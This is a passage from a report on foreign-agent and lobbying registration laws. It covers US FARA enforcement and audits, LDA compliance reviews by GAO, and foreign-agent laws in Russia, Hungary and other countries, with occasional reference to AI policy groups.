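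The rule proposed in January 2025 would write the narrower approach into the regulations. A group would lose the exemption automatically if a foreign government or political party influenced its activities, was their intended or principal beneficiary, or controlled or financed the body behind those activities and stood to gain politically. In other cases the department would weigh several factors, including how much influence foreign sources, even private ones, have over a domestic nonprofit and whether the public and the relevant officials already know about the relationship. A charity that named its British funder on every report would therefore have a stronger claim to the exemption.

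In August 2026 the department said it was considering a final rule that would adopt many, but not all, of these proposals. According to the law firm Covington, the department gave no publication date in its notice and promised to widen the kinds of exemptions that corporations and law firms use. It is unclear whether charities would benefit.

### Propagandists, peace campaigners and lobbyists

The wartime FARA cases targeted people who spread propaganda for Germany. Laura Ingalls, a record-setting aviator, spoke at rallies against American entry into the Second World War while taking money from a German embassy official. A jury convicted her in 1942. George Sylvester Viereck had registered as an agent for German clients but left out propaganda he produced on his own behalf. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1943 because the law at the time required him to report only what he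 did as an agent.

The best-known prosecution of a government critic came in 1951, when the Justice Department indicted W.E.B. Du Bois, the Black historian and civil rights leader, then 82, and four colleagues. Du Bois chaired the Peace Information Center, which circulated a petition to ban nuclear weapons. The department claimed that the centre was the agent of an international peace committee based in Paris. The judge acquitted the defendants before the defence presented its case, because prosecutors had not proved the link to Paris. By then the centre had already closed, after the department demanded that it register.

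In the 1960s, Senate hearings led by J. William Fulbright examined lobbyists whom foreign governments and companies hired to win favours in Washington. Amendments in 1966 refocused the law on these lobbyists and created the exemption that later protected the grant-funded advocacy group. In 1995, the LDA gave agents of private foreign interests a lighter alternative. FARA.us' *DOJ Publishes 14 New Advisory Opinions* argues that Congress meant from then on to limit FARA to agents of governments and political parties. But Congress kept the broad definition of a foreign principal, so the question of whether FARA still covers agents of private interests keeps coming back.

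### Cases since 2016

Criminal cases under the Act were rare for decades but became more common after Russian interference in the 2016 election and a critical audit by the Justice Department's Inspector General that year. Prosecutors also use two related laws. Section 951 of the criminal code punishes people who act for a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General, usually in espionage-like cases. Section 219 bars federal officials from acting as foreign agents.

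| Defendant | Government allegedly served | Main foreign-agent charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Manafort, political consultant | Ukraine | Conspiracy that included FARA violations | Guilty plea 2018; pardon 2020 |
| Gregory Craig, former White House counsel | Ukraine | Misleading the FARA Unit | Acquittal 2019 |
| Thomas Barrack, investor | United Arab Emirates | Section 951 | Acquittal 2022 |
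| Michael McMahon, former police sergeant | China | Section 951 | Conviction 2023; pardon 2025 |
| Robert Menendez, senator | Egypt | Section 219 | Conviction 2024 |
| Omali Yeshitela and three other activists | Russia | Section 951 and conspiracy | Acquittal on the main charge and conviction for conspiracy, 2024; upheld 2026 |
| Henry Cuellar, congressman | Azerbaijan | Section 219 | Dismissal 2025; pardon on the remaining charges |
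| Linda Sun, New York State official | China | FARA | Hung jury 2025; retrial due January 2027 |
| David Rivera, former congressman | Venezuela | FARA | Conviction 2026; 10-year sentence |

The Rivera case is the clearest recent success for FARA itself. Rivera and a political consultant, Esther Nuhfer, had a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company. They lobbied Marco Rubio, then a senator, and Representative Pete Sessions without registering, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Congressman and Lobbyist Convicted of Acting as Unregistered Agents*. Rubio and Sessions both testified that Rivera had never mentioned the contract. The jury also convicted the pair of money laundering conspiracy. Rivera plans to appeal and has applied for a pardon, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS News, *Former GOP Rep. David Rivera sentenced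 to 10 years* (2026). Officials who met him couldn't weigh his advice properly because they did not know who was paying him, which is the harm that supporters of disclosure describe. But the register did not prevent this harm, and prosecutors charged him in 2022, years after the lobbying.

The case of Yeshitela, chair of the African People's Socialist Party, is closer to ordinary advocacy. FBI agents raided the party's offices, and prosecutors accused him and three others of acting for Russia. The jury found them not guilty of acting as Russian agents but guilty of conspiring to do so, and they received three years' probation and 300 hours of community service. An appeals court upheld the convictions on 5 August 2026. *US court upholds ‘Foreign Agents Registration’ law conviction* (2026), published in The Militant, a socialist newspaper that opposes the prosecution, treats it as a FARA case.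 The charges fell under section 951, however, so the ruling doesn't settle how far FARA reaches into political activism.

Prosecutors accused every defendant in the table of serving a foreign government. None was a charity spending a private foundation's grant, and ICNL describes prosecutions of nonprofits and their staff as historically rare. One reason may be that prosecutors must prove a FARA violation was wilful. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a law firm's annual review, explains that the defendant must have known that the law specifically prohibited the conduct. Such knowledge is easier to prove against someone who uses code words than against a charity that misread an exemption.

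The department can also sue to make someone register, and need not prove wilfulness, but a 2024 ruling limits this power. The department had sued Steve Wynn, a casino developer, alleging that he lobbied the Trump administration for China in 2017. Wynn denied being an agent. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the duty to register ends when the agent stops acting for the foreign principal, so the department could not compel Wynn to register years later. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. Where it applies, a person can run a short influence campaign, stop, and never have to disclose it publicly, and the only remaining sanction is a criminal case within five years. Senator Charles Grassley and several colleagues have introduced a bill that would let the Attorney General order late registration.

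Congressional committees can also apply pressure outside the courts by sending letters, which take them little effort but which recipients need lawyers to answer. In June 2018 two Republican leaders of the House Natural Resources Committee wrote to the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group with an office in Beijing, asking whether it should register as an agent of China. They contrasted its praise for Chinese environmental policy with its lawsuits against the US government, including the Navy. The group denied acting for any government, and no prosecution followed. The committee sent similar letters to other environmental groups that year, and critics of AI have since received similar demands.

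The Justice Department does not always enforce its demands to register. In 2020 its FARA Unit told AJ+, a US affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. According to FARA.us, more than five years later AJ+ had not registered and the department had not sued.

Court and enforcement records are good evidence of how far the text can reach, because a ruling or letter applies it to real facts, but they provide very little evidence of how many groups stay silent. A charity that turns down the British grant on its lawyer's advice creates no public record, and neither does a think tank that takes foreign money and never asks the department for an opinion. Even the advisory opinions cover only people who had a lawyer and were willing to describe their funding to prosecutors.

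### The changes since February 2025

In a memo of 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal cases under FARA and section 951 to espionage-like conduct. She told the FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and guidance. She also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, citing the risk of abusive prosecutions as one reason.

The memo had visible effects within months. Saul Ewing found no significant new FARA prosecutions in 2025. The Justice Department cited the memo when it dropped the foreign-agent charges against Cuellar, whom prosecutors had accused of taking bribes from Azerbaijan. Some older cases continued, including Rivera's. Law360's *Ex-CIA Analyst Loses Bid To Bar FBI Interview In FARA Case* reports that a New York judge let prosecutors use statements by a former CIA analyst accused of helping South Korea without registering.

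In September 2025, however, President Trump instructed terrorism task forces to investigate nonprofits, as well as individual Americans with close foreign ties, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). The instruction is limited to those who fund or support groups that encourage domestic terrorism, so its reach depends heavily on how officials define "encourage". Bondi's December directive on carrying out NSPM-7 did not mention FARA, according to FARA.us, and Saul Ewing knew of no resulting prosecutions as of its May 2026 review.

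Together, the two documents leave nonprofits in a strange position. The department has said it will rarely prosecute undisclosed lobbying for foreign governments, the conduct most people would want FARA to expose, while the President has singled out nonprofits for investigation. His instruction may not lead to prosecutions, though, and the courts would still require proof that a violation was wilful.

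Todd Blanche replaced Bondi in August 2026. On 16 September the Justice Department issued a public reminder that both US and foreign citizens can face penalties under FARA and section 951. The reminder, quoted in the law firm Wiley's alert *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), mentioned covert funding and false affiliations among the methods the department wants to stop. Wiley thought the reminder might signal more enforcement. However, the next notable case fits Bondi's narrower policy. The department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026), published on 18 November, announced section 951 and stalking charges over an alleged scheme to spy on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company.

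### State laws modelled on FARA

Foreign-agent laws took effect in six states during 2025. Arkansas, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Texas require some people who act for listed foreign countries or interests to register with a state body. Arkansas also covers political organisations that have taken money from a hostile foreign source in the past five years, and it lets anyone file a complaint. Texas also bars people from taking payment from a foreign adversary for lobbying. Florida bars charities from soliciting or accepting anything of value from a "foreign source of concern".

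The lists mostly consist of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, so the charity with the British grant would be unaffected, but one with a grant from a Chinese university might be affected. FARA.us notes that these laws generally leave out the federal exemptions, including the academic one. A research exchange that needs no federal registration could therefore require state registration, even if it involves no lobbying.

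## What audits of lobbying registers found

Official auditors have tested how well people comply with the two main US registers, kept under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) and the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA). They mostly checked people who had registered. Other researchers have tried to estimate how many people should have registered but had not.

### The 2016 audit of FARA

The Justice Department Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division's Enforcement and Administration* (September 2016), which a House committee had ordered, found that the register had been shrinking for decades. Active registrants peaked at 916 in 1987 and had fallen to 360 by the end of 2014. The number of foreign principals they represented fell from 2,079 in 1991 to 561.

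Staff in the FARA Unit suspected that the register had shrunk because the department introduced filing fees in 1993 and because, from 1995, agents of private foreign interests could register under the LDA instead. The auditors could not confirm either explanation. Both changes would shrink the register even if foreign lobbying had not fallen.

Enforcement was rare. The Justice Department brought seven criminal FARA cases between 1966 and 2015. One ended in a conviction at trial, two in guilty pleas to FARA charges, two in guilty pleas to other charges, and two in dismissal. The department had not sought a civil injunction since 1991. Staff of the eight-person FARA Unit told the auditors that they would go to court only after someone directly refused to register, which seldom happened, and that they rarely had specific evidence of foreign control.

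The auditors then checked what 78 registrants, about 22 percent of the total, had filed since 2013.

| Duty | What the auditors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Register within 10 days of agreeing to act for a foreign principal | 13 new registrations | 8 late, by 7 to 343 days; 3 on time; 2 with no contract date |
| Report on activities and money every six months | 78 registrants | 39 with at least one report late or missing; 34 on time; 5 owed no reports |
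| Register each additional contract within 10 days | 86 contracts | 49 late, by an average of 57 days; 34 on time; 3 with no contract date |
| File material sent to the public or officials within 48 hours | 457 items with a known date | 278 late |
| State on the material that a foreign agent distributed it | 498 items | 234 without the statement |

The auditors chose registrants who looked risky, favouring those with large payments or odd records, and did not intend the results to represent the whole register. The audit's summary gives the share of late initial registrations as 62 percent, or 8 out of 13. The audit is good evidence that the FARA Unit let people file late without consequences, but it cannot show how common late filing was. The documents that people did file were generally complete.

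Missing labels probably did more harm than late paperwork. A late filing still reaches the register, where a reporter may find it, but someone who reads an unlabelled report may never learn that a foreign agent sent it. The FARA Unit thought parts of the rule were out of date, because registrants were posting on social media almost continuously and found it impractical to fit the label into a tweet.

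The auditors also found that the unit looked for people who had never registered by searching publications, websites and LDA filings, and wrote to anyone who seemed to have a duty to register. It sent about 130 letters in ten years, which is few for a country of that size, and 38 recipients registered as a result. The others either had no duty to register or were still under review. The unit had no power to demand documents from people who answered vaguely. The department had asked Congress for that power in 1991 and 1999 without success. The auditors agreed it would be useful but warned that officials could abuse it without strict oversight.

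The unit struggled most with enforcement involving think tanks, nongovernmental organisations, campus groups and foreign media. Some accepted money from foreign governments and then took positions those governments liked, but said they acted independently. The unit often could not tell whether this was true. The same difficulty would arise with any AI policy group that takes foreign government money.

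FBI agents and prosecutors told the auditors that the American agent often wants to hide the relationship to keep credibility with officials, while the foreign client doesn't much care. The FARA Unit thought the clients did care. If the FBI agents and prosecutors were right, penalties for the American agent should work better than pressure on the foreign government.

Earlier auditors reached similar conclusions. GAO's *Improvements Needed in the Administration of Foreign Agent Registration* (1980) states in its summary that people were acting as foreign agents without registering and that registered agents were not fully disclosing their activities. Reports in 1974 and 1990 also criticised late and inadequate filings.

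### What has changed since 2016

The department adopted some of the Inspector General's 14 recommendations, including publishing its advisory opinions, and for several years it prosecuted more people. It also resumed bringing civil suits. Saul Ewing cites a Pennsylvania case from October 2023 in which a judge permanently barred an organisation from acting as a foreign agent after it failed to register. The organisation did not contest the suit, so the case did not test the department's evidence.

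Formal demands to register now usually have an effect. According to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025* (2025), the broadcaster AJ+ appears to be the only recipient of a determination letter that neither registered nor faced a lawsuit. But the Justice Department chooses who receives these letters, so the record covers only the responses of those it has already found.

FARA registrations are rising. In 2019 the head of the FARA Unit said that almost every FARA statistic had risen "exponentially" since 2016 (FARA.us, 2019). Saul Ewing found that registrations rose slightly again in 2025, even though the Attorney General had narrowed criminal enforcement that February. The Department of Justice register lists at least eight organisations that registered between 6 and 24 November 2026. That pace would produce about 150 new registrants a year, compared with 66 in 2014, though that is a short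 period to extrapolate from.

The cause of the growth in registrations is unclear. The increase could reflect better compliance, more foreign lobbying, or cautious lawyers advising clients to register when they need not. Telling these explanations apart would require an estimate of how many people ought to be on the register, which neither the 2016 audit nor the registration counts provide.

*The Leniency Lobby* (2026), by the anti-corruption research group ACDC, examined foreign lobbying on behalf of individuals. It found that vague, incomplete and inaccurate filings persisted, and that proxy clients and opaque funding also obscured who was behind the lobbying. ACDC wants registrants to declare whether a foreign principal has a criminal record, faces legal proceedings or is under sanctions.

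The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's later *Audit of the National Security Division's Security Controls* (2026) covers the security of the FARA computer system, in which the auditors found one weakness. It does not test whether registrants comply. The department may also have less capacity to check compliance. Arnold & Porter's *The FARA Bar Meets for ACI's 7th National Forum on FARA* (2025), a report on a December 2025 conference of FARA lawyers, observed that federal enforcement resources appeared to be shrinking.

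The new state registers show that a count of registrants reveals little by itself. Nebraska's law took effect in October 2025 and carries civil penalties of up to $50,000. Nobody registered in its first six months, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's Office (2026). Perhaps nobody in Nebraska was acting for an adversary nation or a foreign terrorist organisation, or perhaps those who were did not know about the law or ignored it.

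### Audits of lobbying reports

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its 19th annual review of Lobbying Disclosure Act filings in June 2026. GAO's method is stronger than the Inspector General's because it uses random samples, so the results apply to all reports, within a margin of error.

GAO selected 101 quarterly reports from the 71,497 that covered July 2024 to June 2025 and showed at least $5,000 of lobbying. It interviewed the lobbyists responsible and asked for written evidence. The sample included the AI software company C3.ai and the chip maker Intel, but GAO does not publish results for individual filers.

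Lobbyists could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94 percent of reports, and the amounts in about 2 percent of those reports were off by $10,000 or more. They could support all the issue areas they listed in 87 percent of reports, all the individual lobbyists in 80 percent, and all the federal agencies in 81 percent of the reports that named any. Most of these estimates have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The law doesn't require lobbyists to keep records, so a missing document does not mean that a report was false.

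GAO's two other tests are more revealing because they use outside information. In the first, GAO looked up the work histories of the listed lobbyists, who must by law disclose senior government jobs and congressional staff jobs they held in the previous 20 years. About 22 percent of reports may have left out at least one of these jobs, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. GAO warned that it may not have found every job. These omissions matter because a former staff member may have access to an office that other lobbyists lack.

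In the second test, GAO compared 160 reports of political contributions with the Federal Election Commission's database. It estimated that 7 percent of all contribution reports omitted at least one reportable contribution. Lobbyists amended all 14 faulty reports after GAO pointed out the errors, though one amendment was incomplete. That suggests carelessness more than concealment. The lobbyists' own accounts fit that interpretation, since 85 of the 95 who answered said that complying was very or somewhat easy.

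GAO asked lobbyists whether they worked with affiliated organisations, the outside funders that help direct a client's lobbying. Four said yes, and one of the four had not disclosed this. GAO had to rely on the lobbyists' answers because no independent source exists to check them against. The audit therefore gives much better assurance that a coalition's reported lobbying spending is accurate than that the public can see which company is directing the coalition.

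GAO also corrected some of its estimates for 2016 to 2024, which it had miscalculated, understating compliance by up to 11 percentage points. It still concludes that most lobbyists comply.

Enforcement consists mostly of reminders. When registered lobbyists miss a report and do not respond to a written notice within 60 days, congressional officials refer them to the US Attorney's Office in Washington, which contacts them by email, letter or phone. The office received 12,391 referrals for the years 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, about 46 percent had been resolved because the lobbyist filed the missing report. Many of the unresolved cases involve people who no longer lobby for the firm in question, and the office closes about a tenth of referrals because it cannot locate the person.

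The office took no civil or criminal enforcement action under the LDA in 2025. It has one full-time compliance coordinator and three paralegals who work on the LDA part-time, and its civil investigator retired that year. Officials told GAO that their resources were adequate, which may be true for pursuing missing forms.

### People who never register

The law that requires GAO's audit does not require GAO to look for people who failed to register or to check whether registrants reported all their lobbying, and GAO treats both tasks as outside its scope. The referral process begins when someone already on the register misses a report, so neither process detects firms that lobby without ever registering.

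The political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas took a random sample of people from a commercial directory of Washington lobbyists and other policy advocates and searched for them in the LDA database. About half had not registered. LaPira used this work in 2013 to estimate that federal lobbying in 2012 actually cost about $6.7 billion, roughly double what lobbyists had reported.

The method is sensible, but it also counts legal activity, because a directory of advocates includes many people whom the LDA exempts, such as strategists and writers who never contact officials. The dollar estimate is weaker than the head count because it depends on an assumption about how much employers spend on advocates who file nothing. Both figures are more than a decade old.

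OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in US politics, instead followed people who left the register. In 2013 it found that nearly half of the lobbyists who had reported activity in 2011 but not in 2012 still worked for the same employer. Some had surely changed jobs within the firm. Others may have been doing much the same work while keeping their lobbying below 20 percent of their time, or may simply have stopped filing. Public records don't distinguish these groups, because nobody has to report how they divide their time.

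Taken together, the two studies suggest that the LDA register probably leaves out a large part of the Washington influence business, much of it lawfully, though neither shows how many people break the law. Comparing reported lobbying totals on AI policy can therefore mislead, because a company that hires registered lobbyists will look more active than one that relies on advisers, former officials and policy staff who stay below the threshold.

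Another gap between the two US registers is that lobbyists who claim an exemption from FARA based on their LDA registration need not say so. According to the law firm Wiley's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*, the Senate has passed a bill that would require LDA registrants to state whether they are using this exemption. The bill went to the House at the end of 2025. It would help the FARA Unit, whose staff told the Inspector General that they searched LDA filings about once a month for possible foreign agents. It would not cover anyone who is on neither register.

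### Newer registers in other countries

Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme, which began in December 2018, was the first of several recent attempts to improve on FARA. It covers people who try to influence Australian politics for foreign governments, foreign political organisations, or companies and individuals tied to a foreign government. Unlike FARA, it leaves out private foundations and ordinary companies, so a grant from a private British foundation to an Australian AI charity would not require registration.

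Even this narrower scheme affected people few would consider covert agents. In 2019 officials asked Tony Abbott, a former prime minister, to consider registering before he spoke at a conservative conference that an American group had helped organise, but he refused. Another former prime minister, Kevin Rudd, registered and listed interviews with foreign public broadcasters, including the BBC. Both men's activities were already public, so the register added little.

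Australia's parliamentary intelligence committee reviewed the country's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme and reported in March 2024 that it had significant flaws and needed substantial reform. The committee's findings are more useful than the number of registrants, because a scheme can record many speeches by former politicians while missing the concealed arrangements it was meant to expose.

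The United Kingdom opened its Foreign Influence Registration Scheme on 1 July 2025. Anyone whom a foreign state directs to influence politics in the UK must register within 28 days. A second tier covers a much wider range of activities for states that ministers specify, beginning with Russia and Iran. Canada's Parliament passed a law for its own registry in June 2024, with an independent commissioner and a 14-day deadline. Both laws target foreign states and bodies connected to them, so neither would normally cover a private philanthropy. This makes the duty to register clearer and spares many charities, but private companies and wealthy individuals abroad can fund advocacy without appearing on either register.

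The European Union's register covers both domestic and foreign interests. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending and administration, reviewed it in 2024, when it had more than 12,000 entries. The auditors found that it gave the public useful but limited information. Lobbyists had to register to meet the most senior officials, but not to meet lower-ranking staff. The rules also did not cover phone calls, emails or unplanned meetings. The European Commission has since extended its registration requirement to meetings with more of its managers.

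The Court of Auditors also found a loophole in the rule on naming funders. Organisations that depend on outside funding could avoid giving the financial details by declaring that they represented only their own interests or those of their members. A think tank funded by an AI company or a campaign group funded by a philanthropist could make that declaration.

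## Foreign-agent laws used against civil society: Russia, Hungary, Georgia and others

The lobbying registers that auditors examined failed mostly by leaving people out. A foreign-agent law, which registers or labels groups because of their foreign ties or money, can also fail by covering almost anyone the government dislikes. Russia's 2012 law is the best-documented case. Dozens of Russian groups and individuals complained to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges described in detail what officials had done to the complainants.

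### The Russian law of 2012

Russia's parliament passed its foreign-agent law in July 2012, after months of protests against Vladimir Putin's return to the presidency. The law applied to any Russian nonprofit that received money or property from abroad and engaged in "political activity". Such a group had to register with the Justice Ministry as a "foreign agent".

Russia's definition of a foreign agent, quoted in full in the European Court of Human Rights' *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), covered political activity in general, "including" activity in the funder's interests. A group could therefore be an agent without serving anyone abroad. The law set no minimum sum, and Russia's Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it in 2014, held that the amount, duration and form of the foreign money made no difference. Before the European Court, the government argued that officials did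 not have to show that a group knew its money was foreign.

Money could also count as foreign if it came through a Russian donor. Officials listed one group, Gagarin Park, because a Russian charity that had funded it turned out to have foreign funding. The Russian rule resembled original-source disclosure, but it had no minimum amount, and recipients had no reliable way to find out where a donor's money came from.

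In some cases Russian authorities counted money as foreign funding even when it was not a donation or the group had refused it. When an Oslo hotel refunded a Russian group it had overcharged for a conference, officials treated the refund as foreign funding. Golos, an election-monitoring association, turned down prize money from Norway. A court first accepted the refusal, then ruled on appeal that by refusing the money Golos had acted as its owner and had therefore received it. Only an application by Russia's ombudsman led to a review of that ruling.

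The other condition, political activity, meant trying to influence state decisions or public opinion. The law exempted science, culture, health care, charity and the protection of plants and animals, but officials got around the exemptions by counting activities such as distributing free condoms and syringes or cleaning river banks as political. An environmental group could lose its exemption by expressing an opinion on a government decision about the environment. On that reading, no organisation that works on public policy could rely on an exemption.

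Listed groups had to put a "foreign agent" notice on their publications, report on their activities twice a year and their spending quarterly, and pay for an annual audit, which cost 50,000 to 250,000 roubles (€1,250 to €8,250 at the time). An ordinary nonprofit that failed to supply required information risked a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles, while a listed group risked 100,000 to 300,000. A court fined a women's group, Woman's World, 100,000 roubles for late reports and a missing audit, rejecting its explanation that it could not afford the audit.

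These duties added very little transparency. Since 2006, every Russian nonprofit had had to report its foreign funding each year, and the public could read the reports online. The judges found that the 2012 law only made groups report the same information more often. The government never explained what was wrong with the earlier system.

Russia's foreign-agent law at first relied on groups to register themselves, and almost none did. In June 2014 parliament let the Justice Ministry add groups without their consent. By October 2016 the register held 105 groups, of which four had signed up voluntarily.

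The law also changed the behaviour of groups that never joined the register. The Moscow Helsinki Group, one of Russia's oldest human rights organisations, gave up foreign funding to avoid the label, then cut staff and cancelled its annual training courses. Two other groups closed because they expected the ministry to list them. By July 2015 at least 20 groups had stopped some or all of their work because of the law, according to the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner.

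Groups listed as foreign agents lost partners as well as money. A regional border guard department stopped working with Sakhalin Environment Watch against poachers, although the collaboration had gone well. Homeless people refused shelter from another charity because they did not want help from "foreign agents".

### From organisations to individuals

Russia's parliament extended the law to foreign media in November 2017, the same month that the company behind Russian state broadcaster RT's US channel registered under FARA. Russian officials presented the extension as a response in kind. The first outlets listed included Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), both funded by the US government, so in their case the label at least reflected a real link to a foreign state.

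From 2019 the ministry could list individuals who received foreign money and helped to create or share the material of listed media. From the end of 2020 it could list anyone who received foreign money and engaged in political activity. A 2022 law replaced all the earlier ones and no longer required foreign money. Under it, a person can be a foreign agent by being "under foreign influence", which can consist of advice or persuasion.

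The second major judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), shows how little foreign contact was needed for a foreign-agent listing even before 2022. The ministry listed one election monitor, Artem Vazhenkov, after he exchanged airline bonus miles for cash with someone who turned out not to be Russian. It listed another, Veronika Katkova, after she received about €54 from a Russian election-monitoring foundation. Officials fined, listed and then dissolved the foundation over a donation of less than €3, which it could not have known came from a foreigner.

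The labelling rules expanded in the same way. Listed media had to print the notice in type twice the size of the main text, or show it for at least 15 seconds in a video. The notice nearly reached the length limit for posts on some social media platforms. Other people who mentioned a listed person or group also had to include it. Courts fined the coordinator of an environmental group 100,000 roubles for publishing an obituary without the notice.

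The 2022 law also took away rights unrelated to disclosure. Foreign agents may not hold public office, teach minors, organise public events or receive state grants. Russian companies may not advertise with them. Shops must sell their books in opaque packaging marked "18+", and the ministry publishes their dates of birth and tax numbers. Since January 2026 foreign agents have paid a flat 30 percent income tax, while other Russians pay between 13 and 22 percent.

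### Closures and criminal cases

Memorial, which documented Soviet repression and monitored human rights, had two main organisations, International Memorial and the Memorial Human Rights Centre. After listing them as foreign agents, officials fined them repeatedly for not labelling material, including a database of victims of Soviet terror and books at a book fair. In December 2021 courts in Moscow ordered both to close for "gross and repetitive" violations. The European Court of Human Rights told Russia to suspend the closures while it considered the case, but Russia carried out the order against International Memorial in April 2022. The court later found that the main charge concerned web pages the groups had left unlabelled before the law formally required labels.

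In Russia, a foreign agent can continue to work under restrictions, but a court ruling that a group is "extremist" makes all its activity a crime, according to *Civil society conditions in Russia*, a briefing by the Norwegian environmental group Naturvernforbundet. In April 2026 a Russian court declared Memorial extremist. One of the court's stated reasons, according to Human Rights Without Frontiers (2026), was that the movement included bodies already listed as foreign agents.

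Media organisations faced much larger fines. Courts treated each unlabelled item from RFE/RL as a separate offence and fined the broadcaster 948.8 million roubles, about €16 million, in 1,044 cases. The magazine publisher Novyye Vremena, which was not itself a foreign agent, was fined 22.5 million roubles for failing to report money from a Russian nonprofit listed as one. The publisher said the fine equalled 99.7 percent of its previous year's budget.

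Some groups closed without being ordered to. Nasiliu.Net, a Russian group that helps victims of domestic violence, lost several commercial suppliers in 2025, including some that supported its emergency hotline. The suppliers cited the "risks" of dealing with a foreign agent, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Russia*. The group announced its closure that October.

Criminal prosecution was rare at first. Prosecutors brought the first case in June 2017, against the head of a women's group, and dropped it a month later. But Human Rights Watch, citing Russia's main investigative agency, reports 72 new cases in the first half of 2025. The Russian Election Monitor (2026), summarising a report by the Mass Media Defence Centre, gives 28 criminal cases against journalists in all of 2025, 75 percent more than in 2024.

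Putin signed two laws in 2025 that made it easier to prosecute foreign agents. The first, signed in June, lets courts try them in their absence for administrative offences committed abroad, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists. The second, signed in October, allows a criminal case for a repeat violation, such as a second unlabelled post, after just one administrative violation. Previously it took two within a year, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Making It Easier to Prosecute ‘Foreign Agents’* (2025). The maximum sentence for most of these offences is two years in prison.

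### Who is on the Russian register now

The register has passed 1,200 names, according to Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile. The ministry added 178 individuals and 37 organisations in 2025. In 2024 it added 169 people and organisations, according to EUAA's *Foreign agents*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency. The agency's *Use of legal instruments against journalists* cites a count of 327 journalists and media outlets on the register in October 2025.

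The strongest evidence that the register no longer tracks foreign money comes from the Justice Ministry. Meduza reported in June 2026 that, according to the ministry, 96 percent of new foreign agents receive no foreign funding. A study by the Russian rights group OVD-Info found that 80 percent of new entries followed statements against the war in Ukraine or in support of Ukraine. OVD-Info is a critic of the government, but its finding is consistent with the reasons the government publishes for its designations.

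The Russian Ministry of Justice's *О реестре иностранных агентов* (2026), a notice of 4 December, added three people and a project to the foreign-agent register. The ministry said the first two people had spread false information about government policy, opposed the war, contributed to the material of other listed people or groups, and lived abroad. Neither entry mentions money. A month earlier the ministry had listed two opposition parties, according to The Moscow Times' *Anti-Kremlin Political Parties Peaceful Russia and Rassvet Named ‘Foreign Agents’* (2026). The accusations included discrediting the electoral system. Rassvet denied receiving any foreign funding.

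The register is also a poor source of financial information. In RT's *Минюст* (2026), a deputy justice minister says that 228 foreign agents have filed their reports online. That is less than a fifth of the names ever listed, although the ministry has removed some of them and others may file on paper. Russians who look up a listed journalist will usually learn that the government objects to the journalist, but not who pays them.

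### The comparison with FARA, and the Strasbourg judgments

The Russian government defended its law by arguing that the public wanted to know about foreign-funded organisations, that national security required the law, and that other countries had similar laws. Its main example was FARA. It also maintained that "agent" was a neutral word for someone who carries out tasks for another.

The groups answered the last point well by noting that a member state's representative before the court is usually called its "Agent", and that Russia had objected so strongly to the title that the court agreed not to use it for Russia's representative. They also submitted opinion polls that support their reply. In a 2023 survey by a state-owned Russian pollster, 61 percent of respondents defined foreign agents as "traitors spreading lies about our country for money from unfriendly States". When asked what they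 would do if the government labelled a media outlet they liked, 24 percent said they would stop using it, 14 percent said they would use it less, and 46 percent said it would make no difference. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour to a state pollster in wartime, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

In *Ecodefence* (June 2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in a case brought by 73 groups. It found that officials had interpreted "political activity" and "foreign funding" so broadly that groups could not predict whether the foreign-agent law covered them. It also objected to the law's central assumption that foreign money means foreign control, which groups could not rebut because evidence of their independence was legally irrelevant. The court accepted that transparency about the funding of civil society is a legitimate aim, and that foreign involvement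 in sensitive areas such as elections may justify stricter rules.

In its October 2024 *Kobaliya* judgment, the European Court of Human Rights considered the extension of Russia's foreign-agent law to media and individuals. It compared the compulsory label to the segregationist labelling practices of past authoritarian regimes and found that the law bore "the hallmarks of a totalitarian regime". The court's short summary, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2024), describes the law as intended to punish and intimidate.

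The judges also rejected the comparison with FARA. They held that both FARA and the United Kingdom's new scheme require real evidence that a foreign principal controls or directs the agent, and that receiving foreign money is not enough. This makes FARA sound narrower than it has been in practice, since the Justice Department at first told the US advocacy group with the foreign grant to register.

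Russia borrowed the name and the register from FARA but removed the need to prove an agency relationship. The American group escaped registration by showing that its project was its own, while a Russian group with the same evidence would have stayed on the list. Even if the American group had lost, it would have kept the right to teach, advertise and run for office, unlike a listed Russian group.

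The judgments have had no visible effect in Russia. The government stopped taking part in such cases in March 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and left the European Convention on Human Rights that September. OVD-Info notes that Russia has not reversed the closure of the two Memorial organisations and that in 2025 the ministry listed two more bodies with Memorial in their names.

### Hungary

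Hungary passed a milder law in 2017. Associations and foundations that received more than 7.2 million forints (about €22,100) a year from abroad had to register with the authorities and describe themselves as organisations in receipt of support from abroad. Sports and religious associations were exempt. A group that refused risked fines and eventually dissolution. The government justified the law as a way to ensure transparency and protect public order and security. Several leading human rights groups refused to register.

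The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled against the law on 18 June 2020. It accepted that transparency about associations' funding is a legitimate objective, but held that Hungary could not presume that any foreign support threatens the state's interests. It also held that the €22,100 threshold was far too low to indicate a serious threat, and that the register and label would deter foreign donors and create a climate of mistrust. Hungary repealed the law in April 2021.

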